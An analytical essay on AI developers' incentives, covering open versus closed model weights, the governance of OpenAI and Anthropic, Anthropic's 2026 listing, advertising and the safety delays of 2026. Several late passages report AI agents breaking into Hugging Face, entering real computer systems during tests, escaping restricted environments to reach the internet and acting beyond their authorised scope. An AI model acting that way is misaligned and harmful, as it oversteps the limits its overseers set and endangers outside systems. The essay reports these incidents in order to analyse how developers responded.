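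The threshold depends on how else a company makes money, so two companies with the same lead and the same appetite for profit could adopt opposite policies. Meta earns its money from advertising. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that publishing its Llama models didn't undercut its revenue as it would for companies that sell access, according to Fortune (2025). He also wanted to publish to avoid depending on a rival's closed technology, as he wrote in an essay covered in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. If openness were worth $120 million a year to Meta, it should keep publishing until its lead reached five months.

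Followers describe the benefits in similar terms. Richard Bian runs product operations for Ant Ling, the model made by the Chinese payments company Ant. In ChinaTalk's *Why a Chinese AI Lab’s Product Lead Thinks AGI is “Inevitable”*, he presents open weights as a product strategy that draws on talent around the world.

### Meta's change of policy

Meta's position and policy have both changed several times, which makes it a good test.

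| Date | Model | Meta's position | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Behind OpenAI | Open |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Behind; widely criticised | Open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Behind, by Meta's own account | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | A small model that runs on a laptop | Open |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Level with ChatGPT and Claude, by Meta's own account | Closed |
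| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weaker than Wonder; a rival to the best Chinese open models | Open |

Meta's releases in October fit the prediction very well. Within four days, Meta withheld the weights of a model it considered as good as those of the leading developers and published the weights of a weaker one that competed with free models. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* connects the closed models with Zuckerberg's push to compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic.

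Meta's decision to close its model in April doesn't fit nearly as well, because Meta was still behind the leading developers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in June that Muse Spark was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models", according to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026). Meta also had few customers to charge, because at first it offered outside developers only a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even less open than rivals' paid models.

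A defender of the incentive account can answer that the lead that matters is over free models, and Muse Spark may have been ahead of those. Meta may also have withheld its weights in anticipation of a stronger position, since Wang expected the next models to be competitive and publishing Muse Spark would have shown rivals how Meta was catching up. Meta planned to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, roughly twice as much as the year before, which gave it more reason to want a model it could sell. But anticipation is easy to add as an explanation afterwards, and it doesn't fit the timing well, because Meta's policy was already changing while its position was getting worse. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, only three months after Llama 4's poor reception.

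Wang gave a safety reason. Muse Spark had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks, and he said such risks were much harder to control once the weights were public. He is right that they are harder to control. Catherine Flick, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that people already remove the training that makes open models refuse dangerous requests and distribute the altered versions. A company that runs its own model can block those requests and ban the user.

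Two months later, Zuckerberg played down the same risk in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published with Muse Glimmer on 10 August. He wrote that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this had rarely become a serious problem, though he still wanted developers to reduce the risk. Meta then released Muse Spark Open with what it called strong safeguards. That model is probably at least as capable as the one Meta withheld in April, and if so, something must have changed in between. Test results showing that Meta had made the biological risk manageable would support Wang's explanation, while an unchanged risk assessment would suggest that the safety concern had not been decisive.

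### The reasons Meta gave for reopening

Zuckerberg's main argument in the essay is that advanced AI is safest when many people have it, because people with competing interests keep one another in check, and most dangerous when a few laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* contrasts a similar remark of his with Meta's decision to keep Wonder closed. The contrast is a little unfair, because a company can offer a closed model to the public without keeping it for itself, and the essay promised only to publish "some" models. Still, Wang has said that Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, which is close to what OpenAI and Google do.

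Zuckerberg's second argument is that American companies should replace Chinese ones as the leaders in open models. He blames China's lead on American restrictions on training data, and he asks the US government to protect distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for help against large-scale distillation of their models. The patriotic argument therefore also supports a rule change that would help Meta catch up with those two companies. One critic told Chan and Ortutay (2026) that only Meta would benefit if everybody used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. That is an exaggeration for Muse Glimmer, since its Apache 2.0 license lets users take the model and never deal with Meta again, but it's a fairer description of Muse Spark Open.

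In the same essay, Zuckerberg argued against regulations that delay releases, writing that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If a short lead is that valuable, closing a model is also profitable. Meta closed Wonder two months after the essay.

### OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called open release "just not wise" and predicted that everyone would agree within a few years, according to Fortune (2023). In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1, a free reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company had been on the wrong side of history on open release. Later that year, after Sutskever had left, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language model since 2019.

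OpenAI gave reasons of safety and national policy for releasing gpt-oss. It said it had trained the model for biological and cyber misuse to see how much damage an attacker could do with it, and that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. Altman also said he wanted the world to build on American technology based on democratic values. Two weeks earlier, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had encouraged companies to publish open models for much the same reason.

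The simple incentive account doesn't predict that a leader will publish anything. It works better when applied to each model separately. The larger gpt-oss model performed about as well as o4-mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI was selling, and rivals were already giving away models nearly as good. OpenAI kept its flagship, GPT-5, closed and launched it two days after gpt-oss. Google likewise publishes Gemma but keeps Gemini closed, and Meta now keeps Muse closed. This version can still be proved wrong, because it predicts that no developer will publish a model well ahead of every free alternative.

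Mistral never led the industry, but it is better evidence than Meta that developers are more likely to withhold a model's weights when it is better than the free alternatives, because Mistral's founders have run it throughout. It published its early models, then kept Mistral Large closed in February 2024, when that model was better than the free ones. By the time it released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, Chinese companies were giving away models at least as good. Mistral Medium 3 fits the pattern less well, since Mistral kept it closed in May 2025, when DeepSeek's free models were already strong competitors.

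DeepSeek is the hardest case for the account. R1 was well ahead of other free reasoning models when it appeared, and DeepSeek could have charged for it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more a matter of culture than of commerce, and that closing a model would only delay rivals briefly. DeepSeek was unusually free to act on that belief because Liang's hedge fund financed it. It also had too few computers to serve everyone who wanted R1, and for a time in February 2025 it stopped selling additional credit to programmers. A company that can't meet demand loses less by letting others run its model. DeepSeek's decision is therefore some evidence that it values openness, though it had less to lose than OpenAI would have had.

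### Separating position from values

Whether observers can infer anything about developers' values from their decisions to publish or withhold model weights depends on which developers they compare. Observers often treat open weights as a sign of generosity, and closed weights as a sign of greed or responsibility.

| | Similar market positions | Different market positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar values** | Expect similar behaviour | Behaviour may differ because it pays one developer to publish and the other to charge |
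| **Different values** | Behaviour differs if the position leaves a choice, and may be the same if it doesn't | Behaviour may differ for either reason, or match because the two differences cancel out |

An observer can see only developers' behaviour and competitive positions, and has to infer their motives from these. This is nearly impossible when the positions differ. OpenAI charges for its best model and Moonshot gives its own away, but Moonshot might charge too if it had OpenAI's lead. Developers that behave alike may also have different motives. Ai2 and Xiaomi both publish their strongest models, but Ai2 is a non-profit that exists to make AI research open, whereas Xiaomi sells phones and cars that work better with good AI. Ai2 also publishes its training data and code, which allow others to reproduce its work. This is better evidence of a commitment to open science than publishing the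 weights alone.

Comparing developers in similar positions is more useful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to models at or near the frontier and keep their best ones closed. But OpenAI and Google also publish smaller models and Anthropic publishes none, so being a leader evidently doesn't prevent a developer from publishing some models. Anthropic's defenders can point to its concern about misuse and to its safety framework, which requires it to protect the weights of its more dangerous models from theft. Its critics can answer that Anthropic depends more than OpenAI on selling access to programmers and businesses, the customers most likely to switch to a free model. This commercial explanation would look weaker if Anthropic published a small, clearly harmless model, and it would fail if Anthropic withheld even a model that nobody would pay for. In the second case, a strict view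 of safety would still be only one of several possible reasons.

The other useful comparison is of one developer before and after its position changes, but it works only if the developer's values stayed the same. Meta's values may have changed too. Zuckerberg hired Wang to run a new AI division two months after Llama 4, and Meta's leadership, spending and market position all changed within about a year. Mistral is a better case, though much less well known, because it had the same founders before and after its policy changes.

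The incentive account also makes predictions about developers whose competitive position hasn't changed yet. If Moonshot or Z.ai overtook the American leaders and then stopped publishing its best models, that would strongly support the account. If it kept publishing them for a year or more while customers were willing to pay for a closed version, an explanation based on values or state policy would be more likely.

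### How governments change what openness is worth

American controls on the sale of advanced chips give Chinese developers a reason to publish weights. A developer short of chips can't run its model for the whole world, but foreign companies with plenty of chips can run it once they have the weights. Publishing also helps Chinese developers reach users who don't trust them with their data. A European bank that would never send its data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face found that closed frontier models refused to process the records of the attack because the request looked like hacking, so it ran an open Z.ai model instead, as ChinaTalk recounts.

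Chinese policy also encourages companies to publish their weights. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for support for open-source AI, and a company can earn some official goodwill by publishing. Companies still have a choice, however. Alibaba, which can sell access to its models through its large cloud business, keeps its Max models closed. Differences in what each company sells explain this contrast with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai better than national character does, since all four companies are Chinese.

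The European Union's AI Act excuses open models from some documentation duties, but only if they pose no systemic risk, the law's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observed that the exemption does not cover frontier models. It can therefore encourage a company to publish a weaker model but gives it no reason to publish its best. Constantin (2026) wrote in a later article, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, that the exemption rewards companies for dividing their models this way.

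But Muse Spark Open may not qualify for the exemption. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that requires some commercial users to obtain separate permission doesn't count as free and open-source. The law also presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, or fragments of text, and then by six. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters and an Apache licence, is much more likely to qualify. The exemption is therefore a plausible reason for publishing Glimmer but a poor one for publishing Muse Spark Open.

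Mistral has a different incentive to publish its weights, one that would be weaker for an American company with the same technology. Many European governments and companies don't want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers, and they can keep using a model with open weights whatever happens to the company that made it.

### Claims that are about a few American companies

People who say that AI developers keep their best models closed usually have OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in mind. Selling access to models is central to OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, but Meta can pay for its models with advertising revenue, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out. In 2026 Meta used that advantage to undercut rivals whose margins Zuckerberg called very high. Xiaomi makes money from phones, and Ai2 is a nonprofit.

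Claims that developers warn governments about open models apply to even fewer developers. Tom's Hardware cites an Axios report from July that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American officials about powerful Chinese open models. Kristy Loke, who studies China's approach to AI at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies called for a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese models were taking their business, though she also thinks their fears are real. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on foreign open models, so even the claim that American AI companies want protection from Chinese models is false of Meta.

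The opposite mistake is to treat whatever American companies do as the responsible standard and judge Chinese companies against it. The Future of Life Institute gave Chinese companies poor grades for their published safety practices, but it also gave poor grades to xAI and Mistral. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has since set up a team to study alignment and the risks of more capable models, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. The new team is weak evidence of how ByteDance will behave when safety is expensive, as it would be for an American company.

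## Investors, public listing and company mission

DeepSeek could afford to give away its best model partly because its founder's hedge fund funded the company. Most frontier developers depend on outside investors, and critics often say that the need for capital eventually overrides a company's original mission. Investors could cause this by voting out directors, suing them, refusing to put in more money, or selling their shares, which lowers the value of the stock that employees receive as pay. A company's legal structure can weaken investors' power to remove or sue directors, but it can't force anyone to invest.

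### What the law requires of each company

When shareholders' interests conflict with other people's, directors of an ordinary American company generally have to favour the shareholders. Delaware, where most large American companies register, created an alternative called the public benefit corporation in 2013. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose stated in the company's charter and the interests of people the company affects.

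Public benefit corporation status allows directors to give up profit but seldom forces them to. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026), the company must report on its mission at least every two years but doesn't have to get the report independently audited. Shareholders who own at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth, can sue if directors neglect the mission, but the people the mission is meant to help cannot.

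| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the directors | Legal duty to a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit | The non-profit | Balance it against profit, but consider only the mission on safety and security |
| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | A trust elects most of them; the founders can decide the rest | Balance it against profit |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which is listed | SpaceX's shareholders | None since 2024 |
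| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | Alphabet's shareholders | None |

A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI registered as one in Nevada in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, the month it raised $6 billion. The timing is consistent with pressure from investors, but Musk controlled the company, so they were in a poor position to insist on the change, and he may have dropped the status because he found it a nuisance.

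Google DeepMind never had its own charter. Google bought the laboratory in 2014, and DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for more independence until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold more than half of its votes, and the company funds itself from its large profits. So when Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in 2025, it didn't need investors' money, and other shareholders couldn't have outvoted the founders. A developer can evidently abandon a principle even when it doesn't need capital, which makes it harder to blame investors when a company that does need capital abandons one.

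### OpenAI's non-profit and its investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits, at 100 times the investment for the earliest investors. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to make money for anyone. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he was back five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity.

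OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. It reinstated him after nearly all the employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which would have left the directors in control of very little. This is probably the best evidence that financial pressure can overcome a structure designed to resist it. But the directors publicly accused Altman of not being candid with them, not of putting profit first, so the dispute wasn't clearly between money and mission.

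In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the company. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, later made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had influence over the plan because they supervise charities' assets, and after talks with them OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, and Microsoft received about 27%.

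Under conditions set by the attorneys general, the foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance. CNA notes that the company's certificate of incorporation also requires directors to ignore shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security. But almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

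OpenAI's investors therefore got rid of the cap on their profits but not the non-profit's control. This supports the claim that the need for capital changes the terms on which a company pursues its mission, which is weaker than the common claim. The non-profit's continued control is also hard to credit to OpenAI's own values, since the company had proposed to end it and kept it only after public officials became involved.

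### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic relies on trustees instead of a non-profit owner. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but the directors it elects could.

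The trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" for investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that such terms might leave the trust with no real power. The trust was also slow to use the power it had. Its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics.

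Anthropic changed who could overrule the trust when it prepared to list on the stock exchange. As thezvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, and the employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. That protects the trust from outside investors but not from insiders, who also have a lot of money at stake. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, though they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

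The founders also control the votes that the trust doesn't. A company they own jointly holds a single share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Four of the seven founders can decide how to cast it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The arrangement starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, and ends 450 days later. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slow a hostile takeover, and the trust will still elect most directors.

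Ordinary shareholders can therefore force very little. Together they have 49.9% of the general votes, so they can't replace a director or block a policy against the founders' wishes. A $2 million stake is enough to sue over the mission, and many funds would qualify, since that was only about 24,000 shares at the offer price. But the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, so a shareholder who sued over how they balanced safety against profit would usually lose.

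### The listing of 19 November

Anthropic sold shares to the public on these terms and still raised more than any company before it. It sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79.4 billion before fees, and its founders sold another 24 million of their own, bringing the total to $81.3 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares that generally carry no votes, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

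In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to its mission could lead some investors to pay less. Some may have, but the company priced its shares above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and they closed 17% higher on the first day. So Anthropic did not have to give buyers control even when it was asking for the most money.

That is good evidence against the view that investors always demand control in return for capital, but much weaker evidence that they accept the mission. Buyers may have paid a high price because they expected safety to cost the company little. What Anthropic told them in its prospectus is relevant to whether that expectation was reasonable.

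### How to read the prospectus

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic wrote that safety measures could cost it revenue and "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (quoted in Tech Trenches). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company also told investors its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value. Anthropic also warned that its directors might decide against shareholders when their interests conflict with the mission.

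Companies have a strong reason to get the facts in a prospectus right. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can recover losses if the registration statement contained an important falsehood, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Now that Anthropic is listed, investors could also sue over a false statement in one of Amodei's essays, but they would have to show that he lied or was reckless.

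The same liability encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because a buyer can't easily sue over a loss that the company warned about. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports that Anthropic's risk disclosures took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. A warning that something "could" happen doesn't give a probability or commit the company to anything. A developer that never intended to give up any money for safety would still have reason to warn that safety might be expensive.

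Statements about the past are more informative than these warnings. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently delayed training a new model for more than a month. Its descriptions of voting rights and signed contracts are also reliable, since they are easy to check and errors in them would have serious consequences. Its statements of purpose are the least informative. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" and reported the company's admission that it couldn't assure investors it would achieve that purpose.

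A company selling shares also has reason to understate the sacrifices its principles require. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. He also reads the filing as a plan for recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. Executives writing an essay for the public, however, have reason to emphasize the sacrifices. A sacrifice that a company reports to both audiences is therefore more believable than one it mentions only to people who will admire it.

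### Bills that Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic had ample cash when it listed, but it has committed to spending far more. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its operating loss for the first half of the year was only $693 million. Bercea (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, puts its committed spending at about $901 billion, mostly for computing capacity, on contracts that run as late as 2036. The June cash and the net proceeds of the two share sales would cover about a quarter of that. The rest equals roughly eight years of revenue at October's annual rate of $81 billion, and that revenue must also pay staff.

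Anthropic owes much of this spending whether or not it uses the computers. The contracts will be easy to pay if revenue keeps growing quickly, but if revenue stalls, any decision that delays a product will become much more expensive. The founders' 50.1% of the votes won't help then, because Anthropic must pay its suppliers regardless of who controls the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists financial distress among the conditions that distort how much care companies take. Anthropic isn't in distress, but these contracts make distress more likely in a bad year.

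In the first five months of 2026 alone, Anthropic chose to sign contracts that commit it to minimum future payments of about $417 billion. If it later says that it had no choice but to release a model quickly, that may be true by then, but its earlier decisions will have helped to create the situation. Its defenders can reply that a race to the top requires this much computing power, though that argument would justify almost any amount of borrowing and spending.

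### Advertising in chatbots

Developers' choices about advertising look like differences in values, because Anthropic has presented its refusal to run ads as a moral choice. In 2024 Altman called advertising a last resort for OpenAI. In February 2026 the company began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States, for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and bought Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots with ads.

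| Company | Position in early 2026 | Main source of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advertising for people who pay little or nothing | Subscriptions, mostly from individuals |
| Google | Advertising in AI search results; no plans for it in the Gemini app | Advertising |
| Anthropic | None in Claude, with a promise to explain any change | Sales to businesses and programmers |

These companies would gain very different amounts from advertising. Suppose ads earn a company $10 a year from each free user but drive away business customers who account for 1% of its business sales. A company with 800 million free users and $20 billion in business sales would gain $8 billion and lose $200 million. A company with 20 million free users and $60 billion in business sales would gain $200 million and lose $600 million. The figures are invented, but OpenAI resembles the company with the large free audience,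 and Anthropic resembles the one with the large business sales.

Amodei told Big Technology that most of Anthropic's revenue came from other companies using its models in their own products (*The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025). The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home press their employers to buy it. Annoying those people with advertisements could cost Anthropic much more than the advertisements earned.

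The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably reflects their customers more than their values. Google's position also suggests this. The company doesn't object to advertising in principle, but it could afford to keep ads out of the Gemini app while trying to catch up with ChatGPT. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing and very large computing bills, so its change of mind fits the claim that the need for money weakens a company's preferences. OpenAI can answer that advertising also serves its mission by letting people who can't afford a subscription use its models. Anthropic's promise would become good evidence of a value if the company kept it after its free audience grew very large or its business sales fell.

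Amodei argues more broadly that safety and revenue go together. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he said that businesses want models they can understand and control. Safety and revenue may go together when customers notice the safety, but not when a developer withholds a better model that customers are waiting for. Investors are most likely to object to that kind of decision.

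### Why "eventually" needs a date

The claim that capital eventually overrides a company's mission needs a date for the same reason as the claim that companies which refuse the government eventually lose. It also needs a date because almost every promise lapses eventually. If a company with no need for capital has a 5% chance each year of abandoning its mission for some other reason, such as a new chief executive, it has a 10% chance of doing so within two years and a 92% chance within fifty. Over fifty years, companies without investors would therefore abandon their missions nearly as often as companies with investors.

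The two are easier to tell apart over a short period. Suppose the need for capital raises the annual chance that a company abandons its mission to 40%. The chance over two years would then be 64%, against 10% for a company that doesn't need capital. Someone who thought it equally likely that the need for capital has this effect or none should lower their confidence in the effect to about 29% if the company keeps its mission for two years, and raise it to 87% if the company abandons it.

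For Anthropic, a reasonable deadline is 19 November 2028, two years after the listing. The last restrictions on the founders' sales of shares end by November 2027, so this leaves a full year in which they can sell freely. Three events before the deadline would support the claim:

- **A weaker structure.** Anthropic removes the public purpose from its charter, or the trust loses its power to elect most of the directors.
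- **Advertising.** Anthropic shows paid advertisements in Claude.
- **A release against its own rules.** Anthropic releases a model although its published risk report, or an outside evaluator working inside the company, found that required safeguards were missing.

Three others would count against it:

- **An expensive delay.** Anthropic withholds a finished model for at least three months on safety grounds while a rival sells a comparable one, and reports the lost revenue in its accounts.
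- **A real veto.** Directors elected by the trust stop a release or a deal that managers wanted. Listed companies must disclose within four business days that a director has resigned over a disagreement, so a serious clash would be hard to hide.
- **Steadiness in a bad year.** The shares stay below $41.50, half the offer price, for six months, and Anthropic keeps its public purpose, the trust's powers, its promise on advertising and its two restrictions on military use.

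The list excludes any further loosening of Anthropic's safety framework, because the company loosened it several times before it had public shareholders. It also excludes essays, because publishing them requires little sacrifice. If Anthropic's revenue doubles every year until 2028 and none of the six events happens, keeping to the mission may never have required much sacrifice, and neither side should treat the result as support for its view.

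Even a change that fits the claim wouldn't show that investors caused it. One test is whether Google, which can pay for its models from its profits, made a similar change in the same period. If it did, competition is a better explanation than the need for capital.

OpenAI may provide an earlier test, since it could list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). One expert told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure prevented a listing at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement. A request to weaken the foundation's control or the rule on safety decisions would be strong evidence for the claim, because OpenAI would be making it to raise money. If OpenAI lists with both intact, two of the largest AI developers will have raised money from the public without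 first giving up the structures meant to protect their missions.

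## The training and release delays of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down several times in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Critics often say that no developer will do this, a claim that is false if it covers every kind of delay. How much of it remains true depends on how long the delays lasted, what they cost and whether outsiders can check them. If a developer held back a model for months on safety grounds while a rival sold a comparable one, that would be good evidence that it puts its mission ahead of its investors, but critics doubt this will happen.

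### What each developer held back

A developer can delay pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, or reinforcement learning, a later stage when the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards it for doing well. It can also finish a model and withhold it from customers while its own staff use it.

| Date in 2026 | What the developer delayed | How long | Stated reason | Who could verify it |
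|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About four months | Too dangerous for the public | Anyone could see that it wasn't on general sale, but only Anthropic knew when it was ready |
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks | Better controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| August | Anthropic: some cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Its models had entered real computer systems during tests | Anthropic |
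| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its frontier models, and its own use of them | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet | OpenAI |
| From 30 September | Google: wide access to Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear | Customers, who knew whether they had access |
| October | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Anyone could see that it wasn't on sale, but only OpenAI saw the tests |
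| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Stronger security and better alignment | Anthropic |
| From November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until it can flag misuse better | Risk of misuse | Anyone can see what is on sale, but not what is ready |
| From November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days | Time to study a model before it helps build the next | Anthropic, and outside evaluators if it gives them access |

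The table leaves out Anthropic's suspension of its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, because the Trump administration forced it.

Developers kept releasing new models throughout these months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted a hold on its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Meta released two models in October.

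Google's releases are the most relevant to the claim, because they show that Anthropic postponed pretraining while at least one close rival was launching models quickly. OpenAI is a less clear comparison because it paused some of its own work twice, in August and September, for a total of 25 days. One reader argued in the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) that safety problems had slowed OpenAI in the autumn by about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. If so, Anthropic may have found the delay easier because it didn't expect to lose ground to OpenAI.

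### What a delay can reveal about a company

A delay can refute the claim about rivals regardless of the company's motive. It also shows that the company values safety only if a company indifferent to safety would not have delayed. The economist Michael Spence studied this kind of problem in "Job Market Signaling" (1973). Employers in his model can't directly observe which applicants are able. They can use degrees to identify them, even if applicants learn nothing useful at university, as long as studying is so much harder for less able people that they don't find a degree worth the effort. Economists call an action that reveals a hidden trait in this way a costly signal.

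Let *c* be the profit that a developer expects to lose by delaying, and *g* what any developer would gain, such as goodwill, fewer lawsuits and better protection from thieves. A developer that cares about safety also values the safety itself, at *s*. An indifferent developer delays if *g* > *c*, and one that cares delays if *g* + *s* > *c*. Only the developer that cares will delay when

*g* < *c* < *g* + *s*.

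If *g* is $1 billion and *s* is $2 billion (invented figures), both developers would make a delay costing $500 million, so that delay wouldn't show which one cares. Only the developer that cares would make a delay costing $2 billion, so that delay would identify it. Neither would make a delay costing $4 billion, so refusing one that expensive doesn't prove indifference.

Outsiders also have to be able to check that the delay happened. Otherwise, an indifferent company would gladly announce a delay and carry on as usual, since it would get the goodwill and lose nothing.

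Anthropic's reputation for caution owes a lot to a delay in 2022. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished training its first Claude model that summer, and Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME thought the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and many people who work on AI safety took it as a sign of commitment. But how much commitment it shows depends on how much Amodei expected the delay to cost. He knew that Claude could make his company rich and famous, but few people at the time foresaw how popular chatbots would become.

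### Pauses after break-ins

In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by the company, says its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. A company indifferent to the harm would probably also have paused, because another attack could have brought lawsuits and investigations, and an agent that can get out of its test environment might also leak the company's own secrets.

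The same reasoning applies to September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI therefore had practical reasons to stop training until it had fixed the flaws.

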